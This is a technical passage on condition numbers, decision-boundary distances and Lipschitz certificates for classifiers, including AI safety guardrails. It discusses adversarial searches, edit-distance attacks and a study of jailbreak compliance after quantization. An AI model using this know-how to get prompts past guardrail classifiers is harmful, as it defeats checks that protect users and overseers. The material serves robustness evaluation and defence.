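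In this example, sensitivity and distance still agree as long as both use the same measure. *Almost sharp bounds on the componentwise distance to the nearest singular matrix* (Rump, 1997) proves that this holds for all square matrices, up to a factor. Let K be the smallest componentwise condition number that rescaling the columns of an n × n matrix can achieve. Changing each entry by a relative amount of at most (3 + 2√2)n/K, about 5.8n/K, can then make the matrix singular. For n = 3 and K = 1,000,000, that is less than 0.002%.

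The agreement breaks down for least squares problems. Rump's counterexample from 1999 has four rows and three columns:

 0  −1  0
−1   1  1
 0   1  e
−1  −1  1

A least squares problem is ill-posed when one column of its matrix is a linear combination of the others, because infinitely many answers then fit equally well. Setting e to zero makes the problem ill-posed because the third column becomes the negative of the first. The problem is therefore normwise close to an ill-posed one when e is small.

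The problem is also very sensitive to percentage changes. With e = 0.001 and the right-hand side (1, 0, 0, 0), the first unknown is about 333. Changing the bottom-right entry from 1 to 0.9999, a relative change of 0.01%, raises the unknown by 17%, to about 391. Yet no relative change below 100% makes the problem ill-posed, because that would require every set of three rows to be singular, including the top three. The determinant of the top three rows is minus the product of three entries, −1, −1 and e, so it stays nonzero until one of those entries has changed by 100%. The counterexample needs the extra row because a square matrix has only one determinant to bring to zero.

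The zeros in the matrix are essential. If no entry is zero, Rump shows that the relative distance to the nearest ill-posed problem is at most φ(mn)^(3/4)/K for a matrix with m rows and n columns, where K is the componentwise condition number without any rescaling and φ is the ratio of the largest entry to the smallest in absolute value. When the entries are closer in size, percentage changes differ less from absolute ones and the bound is tighter.

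A classifier's score can also be sensitive to its input without being near the decision boundary. The score 2 + sin(1000x) changes sharply with tiny changes in x but never reaches zero, so the label never flips. An evaluator who cares about percentage changes therefore has to measure the smallest percentage change in the input that flips the label, and can't infer it from how much the score changes.

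### Changing the weights

Unlike users, a guardrail's operator can change its weights, most often through quantization, which compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Rounding during computation has a similar effect. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) represents the rounding error in a layer with weights W as a small change ΔW, so the computed result is the exact result of a layer with weights W + ΔW.

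For a linear score F(x) = wᵀx + b with b fixed, perturbing the weights and perturbing the input turn out to be equally dangerous in relative terms. The shortest input perturbation that brings the score to zero has length |F(x)|/‖w‖, the score divided by its slope. Adding v to the weights changes the score by vᵀx, which is at most ‖v‖‖x‖ in size. To bring the score to zero, v must have length at least |F(x)|/‖x‖, and a change of that length along x is enough. Dividing the size of the input by the first length, or the size of the weights by the second, gives the same number:

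C = ‖w‖‖x‖ / |F(x)|

At (1, 0.6), where C ≈ 14.6, changing the weights by 6.9%, from (3, 4) to about (2.71, 3.82), produces a tie, as does changing the input by 6.9%. The two percentages are equal only if b is fixed. If b can change along with the weights, a 3.7% change in the combined vector (w, b) is enough. In a network with many layers, weights and inputs no longer enter the score symmetrically, so an evaluator has to measure the two distances separately. Perturbing the weights also moves the boundary for every input, whereas perturbing an input affects only one decision.

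*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) gives a simple condition for a label to survive compression. If no class score changes by more than η, any label with a margin above 2η stays the same, because the top score falls by at most η and every other score rises by at most η. Many labels fail this test in practice. Kiselev compressed the weights of an image classifier to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, but 5.3% of all decisions and 24.5% of low-margin decisions changed. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of these changes because corrections offset new errors, and a switch from one wrong label to another leaves accuracy the same.

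The original margins can predict how many labels will flip. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the margin after weight rounding was roughly the margin before it minus a constant that ranged from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. A line fitted to half of the test items predicted the flip rate of the other half to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. At 3 bits the line explained only 39% of the variation in margins, so it is much less useful for predicting which particular labels will flip.

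The size of a weight change doesn't determine its effect. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compressed three small chat models to 4 bits and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, one model's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the original weights in six separate draws. Compliance fell by an average of 1.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the change in single draws ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Adding half the real rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points and barely changed the probability the model assigned to ordinary text. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better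 at recognizing harm.

Six draws is a small sample, and a judge model's verdict on a whole reply is a noisier label than a classifier's output. The result still fits the geometry, because a distance in weight space is the length of the worst change, and most changes of that length point in less harmful directions. To find out what a particular compression does, an operator has to compare the compressed model with the original on the safety task itself. General quality scores can't replace that comparison, since *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found compressed models that kept acceptable quality while their refusals had materially degraded.

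### Counting edits to the text

An attacker who can only type can change only the text. The usual measure of the change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. An evaluator can count edits in characters, words or tokens.

When distance is counted in token edits, the natural size of a prompt is its distance from the empty text. A 50-token prompt has size 50, because deleting it takes 50 edits. Suppose no single edit changes the prompt's label but some pair of edits does. The boundary distance, here the number of edits to the nearest prompt with another label, is then 2, and C = 50/2 = 25. An attacker has to change 4% of the prompt. Changing the label always takes at least one edit, so C can't exceed the number of tokens and no prompt is ill-posed under this measure.

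C is less useful for comparing prompts of different lengths. If someone pads the prompt with 950 irrelevant tokens and two edits still flip the label, C rises from 25 to 500, although the attacker does no less work. The number of edits is then the better measure to report.

Establishing the smallest number of token edits that flips the classifier's decision takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has about 5 million substitutions, 5.1 million insertions and 50 deletions. An evaluator would have to run the classifier on about 10 million prompts to rule out a flip after one edit, and on about 50 trillion to rule out a flip after two. Certificates for text edits are meant to avoid checking every edited prompt.

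Edit distance ignores meaning. Deleting "not" from "Explain how not to start a forest fire" turns a safety question into a request for help with arson. A good classifier should change its label, so the boundary distance should be 1. A certificate that no one-word edit changes the label would prove that the classifier mislabels one of the two prompts.

A sentence can also keep its meaning after many edits. Casadio and colleagues list "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" among the ways to ask whether a chatbot is human. Turning the first question into the second takes five single-word edits, so a guarantee for up to two edits around the first doesn't cover the second.

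Evaluators can limit the mismatch by narrowing the permitted edits, for example to typing errors or to substitutions from a list of synonyms. If the label stays the same under all of these edits, the result is more meaningful, because few of them should change the correct answer. But an attacker can also use rewordings that the list's compilers didn't think of.

### Embeddings and hidden states

Changes to a prompt can be measured by distance between vectors instead of by number of edits, because a network tends to place texts with similar meanings near each other. The option closest to the text itself is to perturb the embedding of each token. This models rounding, or an attacker who runs a copy of the model and can feed it vectors directly. It misses insertions and deletions, which change the number of vectors, and it can also miss every real substitution. For example, if the nearest other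 token's embedding is 1 unit away and the certified radius is 0.3, the certificate covers infinitely many vectors but no other prompt.

Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They work with embeddings of whole sentences and find that a small ball around a sentence is easier to verify than a large one but contains fewer other sentences. The gap also arises when sentences with different meanings lie close together. In their example, a language model asked to rephrase a message asking whether the chatbot was human produced a different question, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that question falls inside the verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it. To address the gap, they build the region around a sentence and a set of its rewordings, using a box rotated to fit them closely. These boxes were easier to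 verify than balls and more likely to contain rewordings that the researchers hadn't used to build them.

Hidden states deeper in the network have two further advantages. If a classifier summarizes the prompt in a single hidden state, that vector has the same length for 5 words as for 500, so insertions and deletions need no special treatment. If the score is then the sigmoid of a linear function wᵀx + b of that vector x, the boundary is flat, and the distance to it at threshold τ is exactly |wᵀx + b − ln(τ/(1 − τ))|/‖w‖. Kezins and colleagues verified guardrail classifiers at this hidden state but could not turn the failures they found back into prompts.

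A point near a real hidden state may correspond to no text. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its hidden states, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt. Their proof treats the squared distance between one prompt's steered state and another prompt's natural state as a function of the model's weights and the added vector. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. It can't be zero everywhere, because two different prompts almost surely have different states when the added vector is zero. The probability that a steered state matches a given prompt's state is therefore zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that it matches at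 least one is also zero. The result also covers steering vectors that researchers extract from the model itself. Searches for matching prompts in three language models found none.

The theorem assumes that hidden states are exact real numbers. A state with 4,096 entries in bfloat16 can take at most 2^65,536 values, fewer than the number of 4,000-token prompts over a vocabulary of 100,000. Some prompts must therefore share a state on a real computer, although nobody could find them by search. More importantly, an attacker only needs a prompt whose hidden state lands on the other side of the boundary, not an exact match.

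A small hidden-state perturbation that flips the label gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but it does not show that any prompt produces the perturbed state. A certified radius gives a lower bound that does apply to real prompts. If the radius is 0.3, every prompt with a different label has a hidden state at least 0.3 away. The radius does not give a minimum number of edits, because changing a single word can move the hidden state much farther than 0.3.

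## Estimating the distance to the boundary without a guarantee

Computing the exact boundary distance for a large neural network usually takes too long to be practical. Evaluators can estimate it more quickly by dividing the score by its slope, or by searching for a small perturbation that flips the label. The slope estimate can be too high or too low, while the search can err only by overestimating the distance, which understates the condition number.

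### Dividing the score by its slope

If a score kept falling at its present rate, it would reach zero after a distance of

|F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

This estimate, called the linearized distance, is exact in the running example, F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, whose slope is 5 everywhere. With several classes, the evaluator divides the winner's lead over each other class by the slope of that lead and takes the smallest result.

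For the cubed score F³, the linearized distance at (3, 4) is 8,000/6,000 = 4/3, a third of the true distance of 4. The estimate is too low because the cubed score is steep at (3, 4) and flattens out near the boundary.

A score that flattens out far from the boundary causes the opposite error. Suppose the classifier passes F through a sigmoid and compares the result with a threshold of 0.5, which leaves every label unchanged. At (3, 4) the sigmoid is only about two-billionths below 1, and its slope is about 0.00000001. Dividing the margin of 0.5 by this slope gives a distance of about 48 million, although the true distance is still 4. Many classifiers report their scores as probabilities, so this mistake is easy to make. The evaluator can avoid it by linearizing the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

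The evaluator can often improve the estimate by taking the linearized step, computing the score and slope at the new point, and stepping again. For the cubed score, each step covers a third of the remaining distance, so ten steps cover 3.93 of the 4 units. If the boundary is curved, the steps can change direction and end at a boundary point that is not the nearest one.

Some classifiers avoid the problem by design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes signed distance classifiers, whose score has a slope of exactly 1 in a region around the boundary. Near the boundary, the absolute value of the score therefore equals the distance, and the sign shows which side the input is on. Dividing F by 5 turns the running example into such a classifier.

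### Searching for a label change

If a perturbation of length r flips the label, the boundary distance is at most r and the condition number C is at least ‖x‖/r. Suppose an evaluator tries to flip the label of (3, 4) by changing only the first coordinate. The score reaches zero at x₁ = −3.67, which is 6.67 units away, so C is at least 5/6.67 = 0.75. The true value is higher, 1.25, because the shortest path to the boundary changes both coordinates.

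Searches on images usually choose a direction from the slopes of the scores. Beerens and Higham compared two versions on handwritten digits. The simpler one solves the linearized problem once and tests finely spaced multiples of the solution until the label changes. The iterative one takes a tenth of the proposed step, recomputes the slopes and repeats this about 30 times, while keeping every pixel within the allowed brightness range. They ran the search for each of the nine other digits and kept the smallest perturbation to find the nearest wrong label.

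The iterative version found clearly smaller perturbations than the simpler one, and did slightly better than DeepFool and projected gradient descent, two standard attacks. The digits and the network were the same each time, so the true distances to the boundary did not change and only the upper bounds on them improved. A better search might lower the bounds further.

These searches don't require access to the network's weights. Beerens and Higham also estimated the slopes by changing one pixel at a time by 0.001 and recording how the scores changed. Each set of slopes takes 785 evaluations of the network, one for the original image and one for each of its 784 pixels. These attacks worked essentially as well as attacks that used exact slopes. An attacker who sees only the final label can't use this method, because changing a pixel by 0.001 almost never changes the label.

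### A test on handwritten digits

An evaluator who wants to avoid a search for every input could compute a classical condition number from the slopes alone. Beerens and Higham tested this with

μ₂(x) = ‖J(x)‖ ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖

where F(x) is now the list of ten scores, one per digit, and J(x) is the matrix of their slopes with respect to each pixel. Their network had a single hidden layer of 100 units and classified 97% of test digits correctly. For 1,000 correctly classified digits, they compared μ₂ with the relative size of the smallest perturbation that the iterative search found.

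With the correlation of −0.52 mentioned earlier, a straight line through the data would explain only about 27% of the variation. For componentwise changes, it would explain about 11%.

One likely reason for the weak correlation is that μ₂ ignores the margin. It divides by the combined size of all the scores, which is a poor measure of how far the winner is ahead. Suppose the harmful class in the running example has the score F(x) + 100 and the harmless class always has the score 100. The labels are the same as before, so C is still 1.25 at (3, 4) and 14.6 at (1, 0.6). But μ₂ is 0.16 at (3, 4) and 0.04 at (1, 0.6), so it ranks the fragile input, (1, 0.6), as the safer one.

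The norm of J has a similar defect because it measures the largest change in the scores that a small perturbation can cause, even if that perturbation raises all ten scores equally and leaves the winner's lead unchanged. Dividing the slope of the lead by the lead and multiplying by ‖x‖ corrects both defects. The result is the size of the input divided by its linearized distance, which equals C when the scores are linear.

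Even a perfect measure would not have reached a correlation of −1 in this test. The size of the smallest perturbation is proportional to 1/C, so plotting it against C gives a curve, but correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line. The search also overestimates some distances, which adds noise.

### Condition numbers of weight matrices

Several papers on robust training use "condition number" for a property of the network's weights. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The condition number κ(W) is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, divided by the smallest. In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) prove that, for a network without the constant vectors, the classical condition number of the output is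 at most the product of the condition numbers of the weight matrices and nonlinear functions. If all of these are small, a small relative change in the input causes only a modest relative change in the scores.

A layer with a small κ(W) can still magnify perturbations. For example, W = 100·I has κ(W) = 1 because it stretches every vector by the same factor, 100. Suppose a layer computes 100x − (97, 96) and the rest of the classifier applies F to the result. The layer turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 4), which is 4 units from the boundary and has C = 1.25. But a change of 0.04 in the original input can reach the boundary, so C measured at the input is 1.41/0.04 ≈ 35. The two values differ because of the constant vector. Without it, the layer would magnify the input and the perturbation equally, and C would stay the same.

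Weight condition numbers are also the same for every input, because all inputs pass through the same matrices. In the running example, (3, 4) and (1, 0.6) have the same weight condition numbers, although one label is far more fragile than the other.

Early experimental results were mixed. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, suggested that ill-conditioned weights contribute to a network's fragility. They added a penalty to training that pushes each weight matrix towards stretching all vectors equally. They also combined it with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. Their attack shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, and uses the slopes to decide whether to brighten or darken it. For one network on handwritten digits, the results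 were:

| Training | Largest κ(W) in any layer | Accuracy under shifts of 0.1 | Accuracy under shifts of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 79.1% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary with penalty | 3.7 | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial | 121.8 | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial with penalty | 23.5 | 96.6% | 97.9% |

With both kinds of training, the penalty lowered κ(W) and raised accuracy under attack. But adversarial training alone made κ(W) seven times as large while raising accuracy under shifts of 0.3 from 2.4% to 87.3%. Someone choosing between the first and third networks by weight condition number would have picked the much more fragile one.

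The last row also shows how a search can miss nearby boundary points. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 may also change it by only 0.1, so true robustness can't be higher at 0.3 than at 0.1. Yet the measured accuracy rises from 96.6% at 0.1 to 97.9% at 0.3. The model therefore classified at least 1.3% of the digits correctly after the larger shift but incorrectly after the smaller one. The attack tries only one shift at each size, and the largest permitted shift is not always the most effective.

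Later papers apply similar penalties to compressed networks. Savostianova and colleagues found that training networks with low-rank matrices, which need fewer parameters, sharply increased the condition numbers of the weights. Keeping the stretch factors within a narrow band let these networks match or exceed the full network's accuracy under attack. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a similar penalty improved robustness in networks with at least 90% of their connections removed.

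Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let L be the most the gap between two class scores can change per unit of perturbation near the input. Their theorem is that L/(2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W), and they prove it by treating the network as a single matrix W. For a single matrix, L can't exceed 2‖W‖, so the left side is at most 1, and a condition number is always at least 1. The inequality therefore holds for every matrix, well-conditioned or not, so it can't explain why the penalty helped.

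### Random noise and the worst direction

Testers can also add random noise to an input many times and count how often the label changes. This doesn't require computing slopes, but it can make a fragile label look secure.

The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest route to the boundary is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a flat boundary, a random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest one to flip the label. The factor is 28 for an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, and about 55 for a small color photograph with 3,072 pixel values.

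Suppose an input with 4,096 entries lies 1 unit from a flat boundary, and a tester adds normally distributed noise with a typical length of 20. The noise in each direction then has a standard deviation of 20/√4,096 ≈ 0.31. The label changes only if the noise moves the input more than 1 unit towards the boundary, which is 3.2 standard deviations and happens about 0.07% of the time. A test with 1,000 noisy copies therefore has about a 50% chance of finding no label change, even though a perturbation one-twentieth as long would be enough if it were aimed straight at the boundary.

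An attacker with only partial control over the perturbation can reach the boundary with a much shorter perturbation than random noise requires. Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m) times the boundary distance, because the shortest perturbation's projection onto such a subspace has about √(m/d) of its full length. If m is 1% of d, the attacker's perturbation has to be only ten times as long as the shortest one. For two classes and a subspace of at least 250 dimensions, their theorem shows that the length is within about 15% of this estimate with a probability of more than 70%. The range is much wider for a single random direction.

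These results assume a flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues extend them to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and lies entirely on one side of it. For a single random direction, the radius of this ball must be more than 5d times the distance to the boundary, or over 15,000 times for the small photographs. This condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. In experiments on image classifiers, the estimates were very accurate.

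### The weak condition number

Numerical analysts noticed the difference between worst-case and typical errors long before neural networks. Rounding errors can in theory ruin the results of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, but they almost never do in practice. Lotz and Noferini (2019), in *Wilkinson's bus*, quote the remark "Anyone that unlucky has already been run over by a bus," which is attributed to James Wilkinson, a pioneer of numerical analysis.

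Lotz and Noferini give an eigenvalue problem with an infinite condition number. Arbitrarily small changes to its two 4 × 4 matrices can move the eigenvalue anywhere, yet standard software computed it correctly to 16 digits. Averaging the sensitivity over random real perturbations doesn't explain this accuracy, because a few extremely sensitive directions make the average infinite too.

Lotz and Noferini measure the sensitivity in each direction separately and discard the worst directions, which make up a small share δ of the total. The weak condition number is the largest sensitivity that remains. It is finite for the eigenvalue problem because the disastrous directions are rare. Lotz and Noferini acknowledge that rounding errors aren't really random, but the errors are unlikely to fall into such a small set of bad directions without a specific cause.

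Lezeau and Lotz adapted this idea to classifiers. For an input near a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions, discarding only the worst one in a million directions, rather than the worst 10%, still reduces the condition number to about a thirteenth of C. Dangerous directions are so rare that even a very cautious choice of δ excludes them.

This makes the weak condition number a reasonable measure for rounding errors and sensor noise, which nobody aims at the boundary. It is the wrong measure for attacks, because an attacker deliberately searches for the worst direction. That direction's rarity offers little protection when the score's gradient points towards it.

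### The shape of the boundary

Noise can be more likely to change the label of one input than another, even when both are the same distance from the boundary. For example, suppose an input in the plane is 1 unit from the nearest boundary point, and we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. The label changes with a probability of about 16% if the boundary is a straight line, 32% if it is two parallel lines with the input midway between them, and 61% if it is a circle centered on the input. The smallest perturbation an attacker needs is 1 unit in all three cases.

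*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) concludes that the shortest distance to the boundary is not enough to judge robustness against accidental errors. It proposes modeling the errors each input is likely to suffer and computing the probability that the label stays the same. The direction of the noise also matters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, there is a real risk that it crosses a straight boundary 1 unit away when the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, and practically none when it is perpendicular to the second. For a linear classifier, distance alone determines the probability if the noise is equally strong in every direction and for every input.

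Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a set of flower measurements and a set of radar signals, with 10,000 noisy samples for each input. The measures ranked the inputs somewhat differently, and how well they agreed depended on the strength of the noise. One reason is that an input far from the boundary already keeps its label almost every time, so moving it farther away increases its distance but hardly changes its probability of keeping the label.

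An evaluator who only wants the probability of a label change can estimate it by sampling. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point in any number of dimensions. Exploring the surroundings of a high-dimensional input would take too many samples, but it is too pessimistic to conclude that sampling can't estimate this probability. Sampling does fail to find very rare label changes, and in high dimensions these usually include the smallest perturbations that flip the label.

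Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. They used 100 small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 set, all correctly classified. For each one they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The table gives the number of photographs, out of 100, whose label changed within a given perturbation length:

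| Perturbation length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, the boundary was nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first. The distance kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundaries must bend to produce this pattern. A photograph has nine possible wrong labels, and if each had a flat boundary, an exact search would find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary.

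Paiton and colleagues also tested random directions within the space that the 50 perturbations span, and the boundary was usually close there too, so small perturbations that flip the label are not isolated points. But the space covers only 50 of the input's 3,072 dimensions, so only about an eighth of a typical random perturbation's length falls within it, and a noise test can still miss the nearby boundary.

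The distances are upper bounds, since each came from a search. Paiton and colleagues also averaged over random directions, but left out those in which the boundary lies beyond the permitted pixel values, which were up to 60% of directions with ordinary training. The boundary is probably farther away in those directions, so the averages make it look closer than it is.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the photographs and made it flatter. Paiton and colleagues found the same pattern in a second, larger network design. The design affected distance and curvature much less than the training did.

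## Certifying the distance with a Lipschitz bound

A search gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance. One way to prove a lower bound is to limit how fast the score can change. A score F is L-Lipschitz if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. An evaluator who knows this constant, or any larger number, can compute a certificate for an input from its scores alone.

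### From margin to certificate

Take a single score with a threshold of zero, and let M = |F(x)| be the margin. The score is zero at every boundary point x′, so F(x) and F(x′) differ by exactly M. The Lipschitz condition then gives M ≤ L‖x − x′‖, so every boundary point is at least M/L away:

Δ(x) ≥ M/L

With several classes, the network computes a list of scores, and L limits how far the whole list can move in Euclidean norm. M is now the winner's lead over the runner-up. If a perturbation changes the winner's score by a and another class's score by b, the lead over that class changes by a − b. This is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), because (a − b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²). The square root of a² + b² is in turn at most L times the length of the perturbation. A lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L per unit of distance, which gives

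Δ(x) ≥ M/(√2·L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* also states the theorem for other norms. In the maximum norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2 because the top score can fall by the full L while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

Dividing ‖x‖ by these distances shows that the condition number C(x) is at most L‖x‖/M for a single score and at most √2·L‖x‖/M for competing scores. The argument is the same as for Demmel's lower bound, with the margin in place of 1/κ and L in place of the largest slope.

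In the running example, F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has Lipschitz constant L = 5. The certificate is 20/5 = 4 at (3, 4) and 0.4/5 = 0.08 at (1, 0.6), and both equal the true distance. If the harmful class gets the score F and the harmless class always gets 0, L is still 5, but the formula for competing scores certifies only 20/(5√2) ≈ 2.83 at (3, 4). The factor √2 covers the case where the runner-up score rises while the winning score falls, but here the runner-up score is always 0. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoid this loss by computing a separate constant for the difference between each pair of scores. In the example, that difference is F itself, so the certificate is 4 again.

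### The certificate depends on how the score is written

Cubing the score leaves every label and every value of C unchanged, but no single L then works for all inputs, because the slope of F³ is 15F², which grows without limit away from the line. An evaluator can still bound the slope near one input. Within a distance r of (3, 4), F is at most 20 + 5r, so the slope of F³ is at most 15(20 + 5r)². This bound holds only within r, so the largest distance it can certify is about 0.89, less than a quarter of the true distance of 4.

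Passing F through a sigmoid limits the distance that can be certified. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. The sigmoid of F therefore has L = 5/4. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin can't exceed 0.5, so the certificate can't exceed 0.4, however far the input is from the boundary. With the incorrect constant, the limit would be 0.1. As with the slope estimate, the evaluator should use the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

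For a yes-or-no decision, the best possible score is the signed distance to the boundary. This distance can't change faster than the input moves, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and the certificate equals the true distance at every input. Signed distance classifiers are designed to approximate this score by keeping the slope at 1 near the boundary.

Other 1-Lipschitz scores with the same labels can certify less than the true distance. Suppose inputs are single numbers t, and those between −1 and 1 are harmful. Between these two boundary points, the signed distance is 1 − |t|. The score (1 − t²)/2 gives the same labels there, and its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. At t = 0.8, it certifies a distance of 0.18, while the true distance is 0.2. At t = 0, it certifies only 0.5, while the true distance is 1, because the score is nearly flat around that point. The signed distance has a kink at t = 0, where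 both boundary points are equally near.

### Building networks with a known constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, as Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A layer's weight matrix W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, and adding a constant vector doesn't change them. ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative entries with zero, never stretches distances. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a valid L for the whole network.

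The product can be far too large when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. For example, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10) leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each matrix has norm 10, so the product is 100 and the certified distance is a hundred times too small. Residual blocks, which add a layer's output φ(x) to its input x, have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues bound such a block by 1 plus the constant of φ. If φ has constant 1 in every block, 32 blocks give a bound of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

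Orthogonal matrices solve the problem for the linear layers. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any product of orthogonal matrices does the same, so the bound of 1 is exact. Dividing each matrix by its norm would also give a bound of 1, but it would shrink some directions too much. For example, dividing diag(10, 0.1) by 10 gives diag(1, 0.01), which reduces the second coordinate a hundredfold, and a few such layers in a row make it negligible. Savostianova and colleagues warn that such scaling can make gradients vanish during training.

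*Lipschitz Thinking* sorts methods for obtaining orthogonal layers into three groups by where they impose the constraint. The first adds a penalty to the training objective, such as the squared size of WᵀW − I, which usually makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. The second trains an unconstrained matrix θ and uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, this W is a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. The third uses an optimizer that moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

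The nonlinear functions can also make the bound looser. ReLU shortens a vector by setting its negative entries to zero, so many networks of this kind instead take absolute values or sort the entries, which never shortens the vector.

In principle, the constraint restricts little. Dividing a score by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any label. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any single 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded region as closely as desired, including the signed distance to any boundary. Whether this holds for several scores at once is an open question. The proof doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights, and these are the main difficulties in practice.

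### Training for a large margin

Dividing the scores by L divides the margins by L too, so the certificates stay the same. To enlarge them, training has to move the boundary away from the inputs. One common objective penalizes each training example by

max(0, √2·Lε − M)

where M is the correct class's lead over the best other class. The penalty is zero once the network gives the right label with a certificate of at least ε. GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, instead adds an extra class, "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε. The winner beats this extra class exactly when the certificate exceeds ε, so ordinary training for accuracy also trains for certified distance.

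*Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reach its decision boundary. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, although this radius requires a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

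### Certified accuracy on images

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy to date for Lipschitz networks on several standard image sets. Its network has up to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had fewer than a hundred million.

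LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices by small rotations. Exact rotations are slow to compute, so the optimizer uses the first few terms of a series and resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. The network also has to combine information from neighboring pixels. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbors, but these can erase information. For example, averaging each pixel with the next one turns a row of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges joined, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10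 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table shows the best network for each dataset, with radii in Euclidean norm on a scale where black and white are 1 apart:

| Dataset | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
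| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
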